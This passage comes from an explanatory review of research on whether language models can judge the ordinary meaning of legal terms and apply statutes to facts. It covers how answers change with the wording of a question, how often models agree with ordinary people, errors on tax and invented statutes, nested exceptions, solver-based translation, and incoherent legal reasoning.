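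4. Judges who question several models and publish their prompts have less room to shop for the answer they want than judges who choose between dictionaries.
5. Judges should therefore consider models' answers alongside the traditional tools.

The conclusion is modest. Newsom wrote that the best use of a model is to find out how people use a word, as with a dictionary, and not to apply the word to particular facts. (His question about the trampoline seems to do exactly that, though.)

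The critics mostly do not dispute the first premise, which is about how to read the law. They object to the next three. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* also points out a hidden assumption that the question has one correct answer. If 60% of English speakers would call a converted bus a dwelling and 40% would not, a plain "yes" hides the disagreement the judge needs to know about.

### What models learn about ordinary usage

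Waldon and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that much of a model's training text is not ordinary language. After pretraining, developers train a model further on sample requests with suitable replies and on ratings of its own replies. People write much of this material specifically for training, and other models generate some of it. In one public dataset from Nvidia, a model offered "Ring, Wing, King, and Stung" as rhymes for "flung". Human raters gave this reply three out of four for helpfulness and two out of four for correctness. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object that private interests shape the models.

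A model that produces a few bad rhymes may still be right about the meaning of "landscaping". Waldon and colleagues accept that they did not measure how this later training affects answers about ordinary meaning. They cite work by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who compared models before and after such training and found that its effect depended on the question and the model.

They object to the third premise because a model may have learned how people use a word and still describe that usage wrongly. They cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that models generally assign a higher probability to grammatical sentences, such as "Every child has studied", than to ungrammatical ones, such as "Every child have studied". But when asked directly whether a sentence was good English, the models sometimes gave answers that conflicted with those probabilities. An answer about "landscaping"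 may likewise come from dictionaries and online discussions of the word rather than from the many texts that simply use it.

A judge who wants to know how people understand "landscaping" can use an accurate answer wherever it came from. It matters more whether models give the same answer when the question is reworded, and whether ordinary people agree with that answer.

### Changing the wording of the question

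Waldon and colleagues report that Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. ChatGPT answered "yes" 68 times, said 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that it could be landscaping under certain conditions. None of the answers was an outright "no", so they support Newsom's cautious reading that the work "just might be" landscaping.

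Changing the question had a larger effect. Waldon and colleagues gave the same question to Ministral, a small open model, with a temperature of 0.1 and settings that let others reproduce the result. Its answer was that installing the trampoline could be considered a form of landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the answer was that the work was not typically considered landscaping. They describe the added question as neutral, although it hints that the answer might be no. They used one model and one reply per prompt, and they present the result only as a demonstration that an added question can change the answer.

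Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested more wordings. As Purushothama and colleagues describe it, Choi had Claude 3.5 rephrase each of five contract disputes 2,000 times and measured the probabilities of the two possible answers. The probabilities changed considerably with the wording, for several models and training methods.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends the use of models, objects that Choi reports how much the answers vary but not how often the verdict changes. The objection is reasonable. If rephrasing a question lowers a model's probability that a converted bus is a dwelling from 95% to 70%, the verdict stays the same, but a smaller drop from 55% to 45% reverses it.

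Purushothama and colleagues counted how often models reversed their verdicts when a question was reworded. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies and asked, in nine different wordings, whether the policy covered a loss. The simplest wording was whether John "is covered by the insurance—yes or no". Others had the model agree or disagree with a statement, reversed the order of the options, or added a "not". A model with a stable interpretation would reach the same verdict every time.

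All nine verdicts matched in only 9 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs. Some models' verdicts barely varied between scenarios. On the simplest wording, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict for at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of these gave it for all 138.

The 9 in 2,070 is a strict measure, because a single odd verdict out of nine counts as a failure. Some of the wordings would also confuse people, such as the one that asks whether you disagree that John is not covered. But leaving out the four wordings that caused the most trouble raised the rate of full agreement only to 33%. GPT-4 was more consistent than the 9 in 2,070 suggests. It gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 scenarios, and about 18% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the scenario. That is still a lot of variation for a tool that judges might use to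 make interpretation more consistent. A lawyer who tried several wordings could often find one that produced the desired verdict.

Most of the models had undergone little or no training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because they were testing Newsom's second premise, that the amount and variety of training text is what makes a model useful. The results say much less about a 2026 chatbot. A follow-up by Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and, as Purushothama and colleagues report, found that it was relatively stable across wordings when it reasoned before answering. Sensitivity to wording may therefore be a shrinking problem for questions about single terms. (Verdicts on whole cases can change even when the wording stays the same, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*.)

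### Agreement with ordinary people

A model can be perfectly consistent and still misjudge how people understand a word. For an earlier study, more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had judged the same 138 insurance scenarios, with about 30 people judging each one. Purushothama and colleagues compared the people's judgments with the models' probabilities. They subtracted each model's probability for "not covered" from its probability for "covered" and called the result Δ. If a model matched public opinion perfectly, then

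> share of people who say "covered" = 0.5 + 0.5 × Δ

For example, if a model gave "covered" a probability of 80% and "not covered" 20%, Δ would be 0.6 and 80% of people should say "covered".

GPT-4 tracked people's answers best. On the simplest wording, a linear fit on its Δ explained 60% of the variation in those answers across scenarios (R² = 0.60). The only other model above 50% was the largest instruction-tuned Llama, at 52%. On one of the other wordings, however, that Llama model tended to give "covered" a higher probability in scenarios where fewer people said "covered".

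The researchers then used GPT-4's Δ to predict the majority's verdict, and were right in 83% of the scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. The 83% is probably slightly too high, because they chose the Δ cutoff for "covered" using the human answers, which a judge would not have.

One of the misses involved Belinda, a fictional sculptor whose home insurance covers damage from an "escape of water" from an internal source. She fills a bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks and leaks. GPT-4 strongly favored "covered" (Δ = 0.85), but only 17% of people did, presumably because paint is not water. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference, because GPT-4 was told to consider only how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub in the house is one.

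Eric Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025) reaches nearly the same figure but draws the opposite conclusion. It tested GPT-4 on disputes about ordinary meaning from real American cases. The model agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the disputes, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez compares this with how often judges and lawyers agree with laypeople, and concludes that models can track public consensus at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and does not indicate when.

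Both could be right. An error rate of one in five is high, but the alternative is a judge's own intuition, which is also fallible. Newsom proposes using models alongside other tools, so the most relevant test would be whether judges predict ordinary readers' views better with a model than without one, which neither of these figures measures.

The results for newer models are mixed. Petersen and colleagues collected new human judgments on similar scenarios and found that GPT-5's agreement with people still fell short, even when its answers were stable. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes experiments by Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and concluded that models do not currently interpret texts as people do.

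*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) is more favorable. It compares people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable and finds that their answers tended to line up, though they differed systematically on 19 of the questions. If neither group tended to answer higher, a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human one about 50% of the time. On four questions the figure was at least 80% or at most 20%, including 94% on one about detaining immigrants. Overall, the models leaned toward the government and corporations.

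The models' answers were also more alike than people's. Although these questions are about reasonableness rather than the meaning of words, the finding is relevant to Chief Justice Roberts's poll. Asking a model 100 times is a poor substitute for asking 100 people, because the answers may make opinion look more united than it is. The same caution applies to the 30 similar answers that reassured Newsom in *Deleon*. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models can also misrepresent how strong opinions are. When judging negligence, for instance, they correctly gave social norms more weight than economic considerations but exaggerated the effect of the norms.

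Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. *Generative Gap Filling* replies that courts can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to rely on it. This could work for unstable answers. A judge could rephrase the question about the bus 50 times and disregard the model if its answers split evenly. Measuring uncertainty would not help when a model consistently gives an answer that most people disagree with. The judge could discover the disagreement only by surveying people, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

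Waldon and colleagues suggest that judges could ask a model for arguments they might have overlooked, rather than for the meaning of a word. For the converted bus, a model might generate the argument that section 12 protects tenants' deposits, and that someone who rents a bus as a home needs this protection as much as someone who rents a flat. The judge can assess that argument without knowing whether the model is a good guide to ordinary English.

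## Applying a rule to facts: wrong provisions, missed exceptions and wrong numbers

Many legal questions don't involve a word whose meaning is unsettled. Once an Arden court accepts that Dana's houseboat is a dwelling, the rest of the claim depends on two dates, a 30-day limit and a forwarding address. Section 12 contains all the law needed to decide it, but a model with that section in its prompt can still apply the wrong sentence, overlook the exception or miscount the days.

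Researchers test for these errors by giving a model the rule as well as the facts, so a mistake cannot come from a bad search. They mostly choose or write rules with clear terms, so that each question has one right answer.

### Tax questions with the statute supplied

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) uses SARA (Statutory Reasoning Assessment), a set of tax questions that the same three researchers published in 2020. SARA contains nine sections of the US tax code, lightly edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 short cases about taxpayers. In 276 of the cases, the question is whether a statement about a provision is true, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes. SARA also includes a translation of every section and case into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A computer running the translations gets every case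 right, so the sections and cases contain everything needed to answer the questions.

The researchers tested GPT-3 on 100 of the true-or-false cases, using ten kinds of prompt. It scored highest, at 71%, when the prompt contained the statute and no worked examples. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, and the best earlier system had scored 59%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the best prompt lowered the score to 65%, though it raised the score from 48% to 60% when the prompt also contained four worked examples. The 71% probably overstates GPT-3's accuracy slightly, because it is the best of ten results on only 100 cases.

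GPT-3 made one of its mistakes on section 152(d)(2), which lists the relatives who can count as a taxpayer's dependents. Subparagraph (C) covers a father, a mother and their ancestors, and subparagraph (D) covers a stepfather or stepmother. In the case, Alice had married Bob's father, and the question was whether her relationship to Bob fell under (C). GPT-3 worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother but still concluded that (C) applied, rather than (D).

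This mistake might do no harm on a real tax return, since relatives under (C) and (D) both qualify. But neighboring provisions often have different consequences. For example, sections 12 and 14 of Arden's Rental Act set different deadlines.

### A statute about rolangs

GPT-3 had probably seen the tax code in training, although it could recite federal statutes only roughly. To rule out any influence from memory, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes out of made-up words. One of the simplest defines a "rolang":

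- (a) A rolang is any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- (b) A soultratessly is any oxideney or any chastiles.
- (c) A parkinse is any portle or any frestes.

GPT-3 had to decide whether subsection (b) of a statute with made-up terms applied to Alexis, who is a portle. Subsection (b) doesn't apply, because it mentions only oxideneys and chastiles. Alexis is a parkinse under (c), and therefore a rolang under (a). GPT-3 restated all three definitions more or less correctly but then answered that (b) applied "since Alexis is a portle".

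The program can make a statute wider, by listing more kinds of each thing, or deeper, by adding levels of definitions. The researchers tested five sizes, first without examples and then with two solved questions in the prompt.

| Kinds of each thing | Levels of definitions | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 97% |
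| 2 | 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 81% |

Without examples, GPT-3 gave 2,272 wrong answers in the tests with made-up words, and in 2,204 of them it said that a provision applied when it did not. Half of the questions had "no" as the right answer, and GPT-3 got about half of those wrong, which is hardly better than chance. Its overall accuracy was still 78% because it was almost always right when the answer was "yes". GPT-3 did about equally well when the same definitions appeared as numbered sentences, so the legal layout did not cause the errors.

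A statute about rolangs tests reading separately from memory, because nobody has ever written about rolangs. It has no exceptions, vague words or cross-references to other laws, so failing on it gives lawyers a good reason to distrust a model's handling of unfamiliar statutes, while passing is much weaker evidence of legal ability. The made-up words could, however, make the task unnaturally hard. Someone reading section 152 knows what a stepmother is and may notice that (C) doesn't mention one, but a reader who has drifted into the wrong subsection gets no such clue from a word like "portle".

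A more specific objection is that GPT-3 may have misunderstood the question. Alexis is a rolang under section 1001 as a whole, so a casual reader might say that any part of the section "applies". The wording did affect accuracy on the simplest statutes, which was 57% when the researchers asked whether Alexis was a rolang "because of section 1001(b)" and 77% with their usual wording. Each solved example quoted the subsection in question and checked whether the person was one of the things it listed. After two of these examples, GPT-3 answered all 1,000 questions about the simplest statutes correctly, which suggests that it could do the task once it understood the question.

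The results on deeper statutes are the best evidence against this objection. With the same kind of examples, GPT-3 still got 13% of the questions wrong on one set of three-level statutes and 19% on the other. In one error, GPT-3 was asked about subsection (c)(2) but quoted and applied the text of (b)(2). This resembles the stepmother mistake and is hard to explain as a misunderstood question. The examples seem to have corrected GPT-3's bias toward answering "yes" but not its tendency to confuse provisions in a longer text.

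### Finding the right line

A model that can't find the right passage will apply the wrong rule, however well it reasons afterwards. *BLT* ("basic legal text"; Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested the ability to find text separately, by asking models, for example, for the exact words on a given line of a witness's transcript or for the subsection that defines a given term. The 11 tasks used real transcripts, made-up statutes and the US Code, with 100 questions for each task. A paralegal should score close to 100%.

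GPT-4 averaged 92.5% on the shortest prompts, which ran to a few thousand tokens, but on transcripts of one or two pages it returned the wrong text about a fifth of the time, often the line before or after the right one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 97% on the shortest prompts to 67% on prompts about eight times as long. GPT-4o's fell from 94% to 50% on the longest prompts, which filled most of a 128,000-token window. The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o may be too high, because the test questions were online before the two models finished training.

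One task is especially relevant to law because statutes keep changing. The researchers altered a detail in a real federal provision, such as a number or an "and", and asked the models for the text as it appeared in the prompt. GPT-4-turbo returned the original text in 44 of 1,000 tries and GPT-4o in 10. If Dana pasted in the current section 12, a model making this error would reply that the landlord had 45 days. The error is rare but hard to notice, because people assume a model is quoting what they just gave it.

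After further training on 9,900 examples, the older GPT-3.5 scored at least 98% on every lookup task. But its accuracy on SARA's true-or-false questions rose only from 54% to 61%, and some of that gain could be due to chance. This suggests that, for this model at least, finding the right text was not the main obstacle to applying it.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Tests of newer ones use harder material, including rules with several layers of exceptions.

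### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared language models with a rule engine sold by Aethis, the company behind the paper. They began with 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which people can meet in several alternative ways. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got all 43 right. The researchers then turned to an invented law on spacecraft crews, whose "flight readiness" requirement has exceptions to its exceptions:

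1. Applicants need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's license.
2. Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt from rule 1.
3. Rule 2 does not cover orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt from rule 1, whatever their age or mission.

A 60-year-old with a license and 999 hours applies for an orbital mission. Rule 2 would exempt this applicant, but rule 3 removes the exemption because the mission is orbital. Rule 4 doesn't help because the applicant is an hour short, so rule 1 applies. The applicant meets it by having a license and far more than 500 hours. An easy mistake is to treat the loss of the exemption as a failure to qualify.

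The whole chain reduces to three separate ways of passing:

> pass = (hours ≥ 500 and license) or (age ≥ 60 and not orbital) or (hours ≥ 1,000)

The table applies this formula to the same applicant and three others. The last applicant is not from the study and illustrates a genuine failure.

| Applicant | 500 hours and a license | 60 or over, not orbital | 1,000 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
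| Age 60, 999 hours, license, orbital | Yes | No | No | Pass |
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no license | No | No | Yes | Pass |
| Age 25, 1,500 hours, no license, suborbital | No | No | Yes | Pass |
| Age 60, 999 hours, no license, orbital | No | No | No | Fail |

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the licensed 60-year-old and the 59-year-old every time. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. When Simpson and colleagues ran each of the other seven scenarios ten times, all 70 answers were wrong. Every error was a wrongful rejection, the opposite of GPT-3's tendency to say that a provision applied. When prompted to consider each exemption separately, Opus made four wrongful rejections instead of seven, but it also made 20 wrongful approvals. GPT-5.4 got all 68 scenarios right with the ordinary prompt.

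These failures had largely disappeared from the best models within weeks. When the researchers repeated the test in April with the same prompts, Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right and the newer Opus 4.7 got them all, although Sonnet 4.6 slipped from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 missed two of 58 scenarios about a construction insurance policy in March, but none in an enlarged set of 74 in April. Simpson and colleagues reasonably conclude that models can change without notice under the same name, so a business cannot rely on an accuracy figure measured once.

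The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, on which the models scored between 18 and 20. Three of the four model configurations gave the same answer to one scenario and were marked wrong, but no insurance professional had checked the intended answers, so the models may have been right. The researchers also withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 did badly when set to reason only a little. It scored 7 out of 11 in the original test, but 11 out of 11 when they repeated the test with better records.

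Evidence from outside the company supports the view that layered exceptions are harder for models than other rules. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tests models on 2,290 legal and policy provisions in several languages. The models did significantly worse on rules with nested exceptions than on rules without them, even when the texts were equally long.

### Choosing among 200 rules

In practice, the right rule is usually mixed in with many irrelevant ones. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a story, a question about it and 200 rules, exactly five of which were needed for the answer. They measured how many of those five each model cited (recall) and how many of the cited rules it applied correctly (precision), and rated the whole answer on a 100-point scale.

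> recall = needed rules cited ÷ 5
>
> precision = cited rules applied correctly ÷ all rules cited

The highest recall was 73% when the five rules came from the same kind of document and 62.5% when they came from different kinds. The best overall scores in these two settings were 54 and 50 points. The models also had trouble applying the rules. About 28% of the answers cited all five, but two thirds of those misapplied at least one. The model MiniMax-M2.7 averaged 25 points when it had 200 rules to choose from, and only 41 when it received just the five it needed.

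Scores fell as problems required more reasoning steps, from 68 points for two steps to 40 for three and 31 for four. Of the six kinds of complication Yu and colleagues built into the rules, exceptions were the hardest for the models. They correctly applied rules with exceptions about 35% of the time, compared with 43% for rules with conflicts.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. The researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, which seriously hurts performance on multi-step problems. The marking was also strict. One item, worth 18 points, required an answer to follow the same steps as the reference answer, and the models earned only 14% of the points for it. A sound argument that took another route could have lost all 18. The rules came from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and books rather than statutes, and the researchers had made each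 one more complicated in five rounds of rewriting. The results are better evidence of how models answer quickly from convoluted rules than of how a model using extended reasoning would apply section 12.

### Letting a program apply the rule

SARA's Prolog translations suggest a remedy. Instead of applying the rule itself, the model can translate the rule and the facts into formal code, and a program called a solver can work out the result. For Dana the code might look like this, where ":-" means "if" and the commas between conditions mean "and":

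```
owes_again(T) :- left_dwelling(T), days_taken(T, D), D > 30, gave_address(T).
left_dwelling(dana).
days_taken(dana, 40).
gave_address(dana).
```

The first line is section 12 and the others are the facts. To determine whether the landlord owes Dana the deposit again, the solver matches each condition to a fact, checks that 40 is more than 30, and returns yes. It can't skip the forwarding address or treat 40 as less than 30, and it gives the same result every time. A lawyer can also read the code to see exactly which conditions produced the answer.

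Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tried this on SARA's 100 tax calculations, where an answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. In the last of the three methods they compared, the model received a human-written Prolog version of the statute and five similar cases already translated, and had to translate only the facts.

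| Method | GPT-5: right / wrong / no answer | o3: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the tax itself | 76 / 24 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 |
| Model translates the statute and the facts | 53 / 13 / 34 | 75 / 15 / 10 |
| People translate the statute, model translates the facts | 86 / 9 / 5 | 81 / 13 / 6 |

An answer is missing when the code failed to run or took longer than ten seconds. This is an advantage of the method, since a taxpayer who gets no answer knows to ask someone else, while one who gets a wrong figure has no sign that it is wrong. But when GPT-5 translated everything itself, the main change was fewer right answers and more missing ones. About 20% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 24% when it calculated directly. That share fell to 9% when people translated the statute. For o3, most of the improvement came from using the solver at all.

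Combining methods made the answers safer still. When the researchers accepted an answer from GPT-4.1 only if its own calculation matched the result from the code with the human-written statute, it gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones, and left 53 cases unanswered. (With only 47 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.)

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each method would cost a company that paid for its mistakes. They counted any tax overpaid, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each unanswered case, which is what the average American spends on filing. GPT-5's own calculations would cost about $299 per return, more than sending everyone to a professional, though this estimate is very uncertain because a few large errors dominate it. Using a human-written translation of the statute reduced the cost to about $16, excluding the cost of the translation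 itself. That added cost would be small per person for a tax code that millions of people use, but large for a rarely used law.

### The errors that survive translation

A solver applies whatever rule and facts it receives. In *DEONTICBENCH*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that occur before the rule and facts reach the solver. Their 6,232 tasks cover federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals, and each task has a reference program in Prolog.

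The researchers concentrated on a small set of hard tasks. They ran three leading models twice on every task, kept the tasks on which at least one attempt failed, and had people remove the ambiguous ones. This selection partly explains the low scores. On the set's 35 tax calculations, o3 did best of the eight general-purpose models, with 44% correct when it wrote its own code. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve results.

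The most useful result is a breakdown of the errors. Dou and colleagues took the hard tasks on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed at every attempt, and compared the models' programs with the reference ones. These are the shares when the prompt contained no examples:

| Subject | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Wrong number | Coding bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 35% | 52% | 13% | – |
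| True-or-false tax questions | 47% | 42% | 12% | – |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing law | 93.5% | – | – | 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | – | – | 22.7% |

Only the coding bugs are peculiar to this method. The other errors could just as easily occur in an answer written in ordinary English.

A wrong fact can make a calculation wrong even when every rate is stated correctly. In one tax problem, Alice's husband died in 2016, and she kept up their home for their son, so the statute treats her as a "surviving spouse" in 2017 and applies the rates for married couples. If the model's code records Alice as single, the solver will do the arithmetic correctly but with the wrong rates.

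In the baggage-fee tasks, a model can get the total wrong even if it has every fee right. Linda, a business-class passenger, checks four heavy bags, and two of them travel free. All four incur charges for size or weight, but the charge on one 54-pound bag depends on whether it is one of the free ones. Counting it as free gives the correct total of $1,166, including the ticket, and any other choice costs $70 more. The reference program tries every pair of bags and keeps the lowest total, so a model that takes the first two bags as the free ones gets the wrong answer. Such errors may be the easiest to fix when the policy stays the same from case to case. With solved examples in the prompt, o3's accuracy on the hard baggage tasks rose from 19% to 91%.

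The 93.5% figure for housing law is somewhat suspect because one of the published examples has a doubtful answer. The question is whether eviction cases in Michigan are "first heard in municipal court", and the expected answer is "yes". But under one of the two statutes supplied, a municipal court is a proper place to start in districts where the district court is not operating, so a careful lawyer might answer "only in some places". The reference program returns "yes" if any statute gives municipal courts power over eviction proceedings, and omits the condition about the district court. Dou and colleagues had experts check a sample of the programs, but the rest only had to run and produce the expected answer, which a program with an incomplete rule can do.

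Simpson and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own product. Their engine is guaranteed to apply a rule correctly as written, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether anyone found the right source or wrote the rule correctly. Its perfect score on their 225 scenarios is therefore weak evidence of legal accuracy, because the correct answers came from the same formal rules the engine ran. A fairer test used 949 questions from nine LegalBench tasks written by other people. Sonnet 4.6 picked out the facts, and the engine applied a formal version of the rule. Together they got 94.8% right, while Opus 4.7 alone got 92.6%. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance. The 49 remaining errors must have come from the rules, the facts or the answer key, since the engine doesn't make mistakes in execution.

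Translation also requires someone to settle the meaning of open-textured terms in advance. The code for Dana's claim lists "left_dwelling" as a fact. If the tenant had rented a converted bus, a model would have to include or omit that line, and the solver would return a definite answer even though no Arden court has decided whether a converted bus is a dwelling.

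## Reasoning that does not support its conclusion

When a solver decides Dana's claim, the result always follows from the rule and the facts in the code, but a language model that reasons in ordinary English may reach a result that its rule and facts do not support.

A model's reasoning is incoherent if its stated steps conflict with each other or do not lead to its conclusion. A wrong answer can still be coherent. For example, "The limit is 45 days and the landlord took 40, so the landlord owes nothing" relies on the old version of section 12, but the conclusion would follow if the limit were 45 days.

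### Four combinations of reasoning and outcome

The steps of an answer can be sound or unsound, and the outcome can be right or wrong.

| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | "The limit is 30 days and the landlord took 40, so the landlord owes Dana a further $1,000." | "The limit is 30 days and the landlord took 40, so the landlord owes nothing." |
| Unsound steps | "The limit is 45 days and the landlord took 40, so the landlord owes Dana a further $1,000." | "The limit is 30 days, but landlords can extend it to 45, so the landlord owes nothing." |

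"Steps" here means everything before the conclusion, so an answer can have sound steps and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, as in the top right cell. Logicians use "sound" differently: in logic, a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion.

Two of the four answers are incoherent. One takes sound steps but reaches the wrong outcome, and the other takes unsound steps but reaches the right one. The answer about extending the limit is coherent, although it depends on an invented rule. A test that checks only outcomes would pass the answer that misstates the limit as 45 days but still awards Dana the money.

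Good legal reasoning can have gaps. Even the best answer in the table omits the forwarding address and the question of whether a houseboat is a dwelling. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tested models on confidentiality agreements, found that many legally sound inferences do not follow by strict logic unless the reader adds unstated assumptions. Requiring strict logic would therefore rule out a lot of good legal writing.

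### ChatGPT on Japanese bar questions

An early study found that incoherence was a bigger problem than invention when the model was given the relevant law. Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Employing Label Models on ChatGPT Answers Improves Legal Text Entailment Performance*, gave ChatGPT questions based on the Japanese bar exam. Each question contained one or more articles of law and a statement, and ChatGPT had to reason step by step about whether the statement followed from the articles. It answered 70.64% correctly, compared with 67.89% for the best earlier system.

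The researchers sorted the errors into four groups:

- 65.62% drew the wrong conclusion from correct premises.
- 15.62% relied on something ChatGPT had made up.
- 9.38% failed to extend a rule to another kind of contract, as a second article required.
- 9.38% came from questions that lacked some of the articles needed to answer them.

These percentages correspond to 21, 5, 3 and 3 errors out of 32, so the often-quoted 15.62% represents five answers.

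One question in the largest group concerned the right to cancel a contract. A person who negligently makes it impossible to return the goods loses this right, unless they don't know they have it. The statement to be assessed was that the person loses the right even if they don't know they have it. ChatGPT restated the rule, the exception and the statement accurately, but then concluded that the statement followed.

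One example of invention involves two people who agreed on July 12 that one of them would do something within a month. ChatGPT correctly worked out that the month ended on August 12. It then said the period could be extended to August 13 because that day was not a holiday, although nothing in the article allowed this. The answer also contradicts itself about the date, so it fits more than one group.

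### German exam answers

Newer models rarely contradict themselves so plainly in long answers. Nagl and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 581 published German exam cases and 531 short yes-or-no questions. Another model graded the outcome and the *Subsumtion*, the step that applies the rule to the facts, along with other qualities.

| | Exam cases | Short questions |
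|---|---|---|
| Answers marked | 6,959 | 6,365 |
| Right outcome, weak *Subsumtion* | 18 | 175 |
| Wrong outcome, sound *Subsumtion* | 16 | 222 |
| Both kinds of mismatch, as a share of answers | 0.5% | 6.2% |

The figure for exam cases is probably too low. The marking scheme lists contradictory results as a sign of poor *Subsumtion*, so an answer with good reasoning but a contradictory result could lose the marks it needed to count as sound.

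Some of the mismatches on the short questions may have occurred because the prompt required the yes or no before the reasons. Unless a model reasons before it replies, it has to give its answer before writing any argument, and it cannot change that answer if the argument then supports the opposite one.

The models gave the wrong decision on 1,541 of the short questions, and about one in seven of these decisions came with sound *Subsumtion*. Among the leading commercial models, the proportion was nearly one in four. Some of these answers may be defensible, since a well-argued answer that disagreed with the answer key would look the same in the data.

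Two other faults were much more common in the exam cases. In 992 answers (14%), the model wrote more than 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for *Subsumtion* and for depth on the main problems. An answer like this for Dana might spend pages on the purpose of deposit laws and barely mention the dates. Some of these answers were also among the 541 (8%) that were well organized but built on the wrong legal rules, as a careful analysis of Dana's claim under section 14 would be. Neither fault necessarily makes the reasoning incoherent.

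The leading commercial models were flagged for long, shallow answers 20% of the time, compared with 13.5% for models with downloadable weights. Only long answers could be flagged, so a shallow answer of 700 words was not counted, and the higher rate doesn't mean that the leading models reason less deeply. They scored highest overall, and only 3.3% of their answers relied on the wrong rules, compared with 11% for the downloadable models.

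### Broken syllogisms

A legal argument in its simplest form is a syllogism, with a rule, a fact that falls under the rule, and a conclusion. The argument "Section 12 penalizes late landlords, so Dana's landlord owes $1,000" does not support its conclusion, because it lacks the premise that the landlord was late.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such breaks in answers to 750 case analyses based on Chinese legal practice. A model graded each answer's conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes separately, and gave credit for reasoning only if the steps were in a correct logical order. The table shows four of the 24 models tested.

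| Model | Conclusion | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 84% | 65% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 88% | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 68% | 34% | 16% |

All 24 models scored higher on conclusions than on reasoning. This could mean that models often reached the right result without an adequate argument, or that marks for reasoning were harder to earn. Average scores cannot show whether the right conclusions and the poor reasoning occurred in the same answers.

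The researchers also read low-scoring answers from six leading models. All six sometimes left out essential statutes and put steps in the wrong order, and all but Claude skipped steps or jumped to conclusions. The published list records whether each model made each error, but not how often.

When marking took the order of the steps into account, the reasoning scores of top models such as Gemini and GPT-5 fell by about 6% to 8%. Stricter marking alone probably explains some of this drop. Lawyers can also present a sound argument in more than one order. German judges, for example, may put the result first.

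### Correcting one step at a time

If an error in an early step spoils everything after it, checking each step before continuing should help. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, built a system that does this for court cases from Hong Kong and mainland China. It works as follows:

1. A model identifies the points in dispute.
2. It reasons about them step by step.
3. A second model, the verifier, scores each step from 0 to 1 on whether it is correct, whether it makes progress toward a judgment, and whether it is likely to lead to the right one.
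4. If the lowest of the three scores is below 0.5, the system classifies the error and applies a matching correction, such as looking up a statute or tracing a claim back to the facts.

Legal experts helped define eight types of error. The last column below shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on the Hong Kong cases when the researchers switched off the correction for that type. The examples are invented.

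| Error | Example | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied legal principle | Requiring Dana to prove that the landlord acted in bad faith | 3.1 |
| Key dispute ignored | Never asking whether the houseboat is a dwelling | 2.0 |
| Biased sentence | Imposing a fine far above those in similar cases | 1.5 |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the facts | Saying that Dana left no forwarding address | 1.4 |
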